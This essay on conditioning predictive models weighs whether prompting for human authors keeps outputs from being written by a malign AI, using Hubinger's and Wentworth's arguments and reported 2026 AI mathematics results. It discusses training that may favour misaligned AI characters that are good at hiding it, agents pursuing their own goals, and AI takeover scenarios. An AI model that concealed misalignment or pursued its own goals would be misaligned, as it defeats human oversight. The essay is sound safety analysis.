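Most people use assistants, not base models, and most results for the newest models come from assistants. Laubrock's comparison suggests that assistants' answers about authorship can be a poor guide to what the underlying predictor has learned. After assistant training, the answers separated human from AI texts less well in 14 of 18 comparisons, and less well on average in all six model families. Asking an assistant who wrote a text may therefore give a worse estimate than asking its base model.

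In the models for which developers had released every intermediate version, accuracy usually fell when the model learned to imitate example dialogues, and later reinforcement learning added little to the loss. Laubrock changed one model's answers by adding only about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to its training. The answers improved on the newspaper and textbook texts, but the model ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. The results of the probes on the texts themselves changed little.

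This fits Anthropic's persona selection model, in which a model learns to predict many characters and later training selects and refines one of them. If that's right, an assistant is still a predictor, but the author it predicts is already an AI. Hubinger and colleagues note that developers usually train dialogue systems by telling them they are AIs, which is the opposite of what someone who wants a model to predict human authors should do. For an assistant, the question of whether the author is a human or an AI is therefore partly replaced by what kind of AI it is.

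In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger writes that the evidence has, in his view, supported the claim that training a model purely to predict text produces a predictor. He puts the chance that such training alone leads to catastrophic misalignment at 1–5%, down from 5–10% two years earlier. He thinks a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning just draws out a character that the base model could already predict, and that models in 2025 were still largely at this stage.

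He expects the choice of character to change as models become more capable. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI badly, so training that rewards good results favours less ambitious characters. A stronger model can do it well enough to earn more reward, so training may then favour characters based on the model's guess about how real superintelligent AIs behave, some of which would be misaligned and good at hiding it. This is similar to a user asking for work beyond the human boundary, except that the pressure comes from training rather than from a prompt someone chose.

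Hubinger is most worried about heavy training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. He thinks this could produce an agent that pursues its own goals, and in early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from it at 20% to 25%. Naming a careful human expert in the prompt would do little to protect against such an agent, because the agent would be producing the text whichever author the prompt implied.

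## Judging a particular request

A user with a specific request in mind can work through seven questions. Each answer assumes the ones before it, so the order matters.

1. Who is the supposed author, and would they have attempted this?
2. Has anyone done something comparable?
3. How long did the author have?
4. Which tools could they have used, including AI systems?
5. How long is the output, and how free of errors?
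6. Do the parts fit together as the work of that author?
7. What probability does the model itself seem to give to a human author?

Most of the answers are factors in one product:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{people}) = P(\text{try}) \times P(\text{succeed} \mid \text{try}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{succeed}) \times P(\text{form} \mid \text{all of these})$$

The last factor covers length, cleanness and coherence. Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, which prevents counting the same improbability twice. For example, an output that appeared too fast is usually also too long for the time available, so separate penalties for speed and length would overlap.

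The question about tools helps the user find out whether the predicted people would be passing on an AI's work, though it adds no factor. The last question overrides the others because only the model's own estimate determines which author it predicts. But current methods measure that estimate badly, so the user still needs the other six questions.

The probabilities below are invented unless they come from a named source. In this example, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a malign AI already exists. If it does, its output would match any request. The user accepts odds of 1 to 100.

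### A short survey by a named expert

The user asks for a 15-page survey of a research area, written by a named expert in two weeks. She works in the area and has published similar surveys. Say there is a 50% chance she would take the job, a 90% chance she would finish it if she did, and a 75% chance two weeks would be enough. The length and quality are normal for her, so the chance that she could achieve them is close to 1. The product is about 1 in 3, and the odds of a malign author are about 1 to 3,400.

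This request is safe even if the user has badly misjudged it. If the model's probability for the survey is 30 times lower than the user's, the odds are still only about 1 to 110.

A survey dated today might contain some chatbot wording, but the expert would still have chosen what to include. A user who objects to any AI help can date the survey to 2019.

The length of the survey could easily change the verdict. Writing fifteen pages of 500 words in two weeks takes about 540 words a day. Writing three hundred pages in that time would take about 10,700 words a day, more than three times Barbara Cartland's pace in her best year. If the expert had a 1 in 10,000 chance of managing that, the odds of a malign author would be even. With two years instead of two weeks, the expert would need to write only about 205 words a day, which makes the long version believable. More time wouldn't help if the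 survey were about a field the expert has never worked in.

### A famous problem solved today

Now suppose the user asks for a complete solution to a famous open problem, in a post dated today. There is some data on how often people solve such problems. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. The share still unsolved after $t$ years fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years:

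$$P(\text{unsolved after } t \text{ years}) = 2^{-t/117}$$

On this curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, a 3% chance in five years and a 1 in 60,000 chance on a given day. These figures are rough. Bergal warns that the rate could be too high if people are more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, or too low if especially hard conjectures are more notable. The data end before AI systems began solving such problems, so they are a reasonable guide to what people do without AI.

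With a 1 in 60,000 chance of a human solution today, a malign AI is six times as likely as a human to have written the solution. But ordinary AI systems now solve famous problems too. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing open problems solved with AI since September 2026. If an ordinary system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving this one today, the probability that it wrote the solution is about 90%, compared with 9% for a malign AI and 1.5% for an unaided human.

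The user should reject this request. A 9% risk is far above the tolerance, and even if the author turns out to be harmless, it will almost certainly not be a person. (If the prompt contains only a title, the model may well predict one of the many wrong proofs that people post, which is safe but useless.)

The Riemann post of 20 November shows that naming a human author in a request would do little to ensure that the output is human work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that Levent Alpöge's four-page note said he had chosen the approach and Claude had supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. If a user had asked for a proof by a capable mathematician, and the model had accurately predicted what was posted that day, the user would have received an argument that was largely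 an AI's.

### The same solution after five years of reports

A more careful user might describe a group of ten people who worked on the problem for five years and published interim reports. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that such a group would form and keep reporting, and a 1 in 50 chance that it would then succeed. The combined chance is 1 in 250, much better than 1 in 60,000. Whether the user gets this improvement depends on when the five years take place.

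| Setting of the project | Chance that people produce it | Odds of a malign AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invented group, 2021 to today | 1 in 500,000 | 50 to 1 |
| Invented group, today to 2031 | 1 in 250 | about 1 to 4 |
| Invented group, 2017 to 2022, model trained only on older text | 1 in 250 | 1 to 400 |
| Real group whose reports are in the training data, finishing this year | 1 in 20 | 1 to 500 |

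If the project ends today, the reports should already be in the training data of a model trained on recent text. They aren't, so the model might assign only a 1 in 10,000 probability to the group existing. The odds of a malign AI are then much higher than for the bare post, even though the user added the group to make the request safer.

The added detail made the human scene less likely. If a malign AI would forge the reports only 1 time in 10, the odds of a malign AI fall from 50:1 to 5:1, about the same as for the bare post.

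Moving the project into the future avoids the contradiction, but the table then has to include the earlier risk of 1 in 1,000 a year that somebody builds a dangerous AI. The interim reports help because an AI that first exists in 2030 can't have written the report from 2027. It could only take over a group that had already formed, which cuts its probability by a factor of five. The odds are still 25 times too high for this user.

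The estimated 1 in 5 chance that the group forms may also be too high from now on, because ten good mathematicians are less likely to spend five years on a problem that a company's AI might soon solve. As AI systems improve, people may stop attempting some things they are capable of doing.

Both safe versions have drawbacks. The older model, for which the table assumes a 1 in 100,000 chance of a malign AI producing the same record, has no information about later mathematics. The version with a real group requires that such a group exist, and in 2026 the group may well use AI for the final step. The advantage of using a real group is that the model already treats the first years of work as fact, so only the ending has to be likely.

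### The capability elicitation frontier

The calculations so far cover what people could do, but a user also has to consider what the model can do. If it writes proofs at the level of a good graduate student, a prompt that presents the proof as a Fields medallist's will not make it better at mathematics, but will still raise the probability of an AI author.

Hubinger and colleagues recommend requests that match the model's maximum ability, a level they call the capability elicitation frontier. Asking for more than the model can do often brings out its best work, but a less extreme request would have done so at lower risk. They therefore advise against asking for "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" until a model can produce one.

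The frontier moves up as models improve, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes three expected stages. At first the model has no dangerous abilities, so any way of prompting it is safe. Later, careful conditioning may still draw out its abilities safely. Eventually the abilities exceed anything a human group could do, and there is no known safe way to draw them out.

They suggest finding the frontier by listing conditionals from more to less likely, measuring the results for each, and stopping once the results no longer improve. The table applies this method to two imaginary models. Each score is the share of a fixed set of test problems that the model solves when the prompt implies the author listed on the left.

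| Work described in the prompt | Chance that people produce it | Odds of a malign AI | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student's routine lemma | 1 in 2 | 1 to 5,000 | 40% | 45% |
| A specialist's journal paper | 1 in 10 | 1 to 1,000 | 55% | 70% |
| The best result of the year in its field | 1 in 100 | 1 to 100 | 55% | 85% |
| A 50-year-old problem, solved this month | 1 in 2,000 | 1 to 5 | 55% | 93% |
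| A famous conjecture, solved today | 1 in 60,000 | 6 to 1 | 55% | 97% |

The procedure works well for the weaker model. Its scores stop rising after the journal paper, so the user returns to that prompt, which has odds of 1 to 1,000. The stronger model keeps improving to the end of the list, so the user ends up with a prompt for which a malign author is the more likely explanation. Had the user gone by their own tolerance, they would have stopped at the best result of the year.

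The procedure finds the model's limit because the scores depend on what the model can do, not on how often people do the same thing. The model's limit matches the human limit only by chance, and a user needs to stop at whichever comes first. The scores may rise past the human limit because the model has started predicting an AI author, which is better at mathematics than a human one.

Even as a measure of the model's ability, the procedure has weaknesses. The user learns that a conditional is too demanding only by running it, so the search always goes one step too far. The results may also level off because the model treats the prompt as a joke or an empty boast, in which case different wording might have produced better work. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem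 about graphs, after being prompted not to give up. Someone who tried only prompts without that encouragement might have concluded that the proof was beyond the model.

### Does imitation help only when the answer is close?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that imitating people can bring only limited benefit. He considered prompting a model for one of his own posts from 2050. The model has to extrapolate well beyond existing writing, or it will only repeat what he has already said. But if it extrapolates too well, it may correctly predict that AI will have taken over by 2050, and write what that AI would publish under his name. Nobody knows whether there is a gap between these two failures, or how wide it is.

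He measures difficulty in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If humanity has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI, a prompt that assumes survival requires five bits, and if the chance is 1 in a million, it requires about 20. The more bits a request requires, the more likely the model is to explain it in some way the user didn't intend, so imitation helps mainly when people were already close to succeeding.

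The user's limit in these examples is 6.6 bits, which lets him request things people would do 1 time in 100. With a baseline of 1 in a million, his limit is 13.3 bits. Both limits are high enough for the 1 in 32 case but too low for the 1 in a million case.

Wentworth adds that ruling out an AI takeover wouldn't be enough. If a takeover were nearly certain, most of the remaining futures would involve something strange, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, and hardly any would contain researchers working in peace for decades.

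One commenter proposed keeping the date fixed, so that the predicted researcher would wake up on the same day again and again, with written notes of all earlier work but no memory of it. This leaves much less time for an AI to arise. But the notes bring back the problem of feeding results into the next prompt, since years of research would appear overnight.

Hubinger and colleagues, however, hope that the first transformative models will stay below max human and still help people align the next ones. This only works if some task beyond a median-human model, but within max-human ability, would substantially change the overall risk from AI.

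They have some reasons for optimism. Predicted researchers only need to find a solution, since real people can carry it out. A model could also repeatedly imitate one researcher after a good night's sleep, and many of that researcher's best working days together might be valuable even if no single day was remarkable. Wentworth would probably not object to this use, because each day is close to what the researcher already does. If a powerful model arrived next month and there was no better plan, he would prompt it for alignment research, starting with research dated in the near future and reading the results before going further.

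### What AI systems did in 2026

A reported result in mathematics provides a partial test of where the boundary lies. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved a problem about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents took about 88 hours, and checking the proof in Lean took another 17.

Whether humans could plausibly have achieved this depends on whether one counts hours worked or text produced. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours, the equivalent of 88 people working full time for five years. But they also produced about 130 billion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, an average typist would need about 16,000 working years to type that much.

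The proofs themselves are also mixed evidence. OpenAI's model also proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with", which suggests people could have found it. But Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, says in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that a human with this result would get an instant Fields Medal, which suggests very few could have.

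The November proof of the full hypothesis looks less achievable by humans. Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients", and Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. To match that, each member of a ten-person group would have to write about 20 pages every working day for five years. But Alpöge expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary, so a much shorter human proof may exist.

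In mathematics, AI systems have passed the human boundary and possibly the ceiling. Restricting a model to human authors would have meant doing without most of these results. At least in this field, this counts against the hope that the first transformative models would stay below max human.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work doesn't directly test Wentworth's claim about imitation, because the agents were asked to solve a problem, not to write as people would. Still, distance from existing results seems to have mattered. OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem without viscosity, and it gave that solution to the agents working on the harder problem. A user who limits a predictor to human authors could do something similar by waiting until one step has actually been completed and then asking only for the next.

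Mathematics is also unusual because Lean can check its proofs. A valid proof is valid even if a malign AI wrote it, so a user who only needs to know that a theorem is true can accept a much higher chance that one did. Hubinger and colleagues considered relying on such checks in 2023 but doubted that it would work. People don't know how to verify most of the outputs they want, and checking by program may itself be flawed, particularly if a person then reads the output.

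The checks in 2026 were not always straightforward. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In the Riemann case, two independent groups announced on 21 November that they had full confidence in the proof. But another Hindustan Times article, from later that month, states that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the code proves the actual Riemann hypothesis.

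Hubinger and colleagues most wanted predicted humans for alignment research, which has no equivalent of Lean. Their hope is still reasonable for work like the two-week survey, where the benefit comes mostly from quantity. One expert would need about 38 years to write a thousand such surveys, while a model could write them in parallel. At odds of 1 to 3,400 per survey, the chance that at least one has a malign author is about 26% if the runs are independent and about 0.03% if they are fully correlated.

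The surveys would be useful, but other people can ask a model for much more. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this because trying a reckless prompt takes far fewer resources than training a model. OpenAI's October results show how little computing such requests now take. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt.
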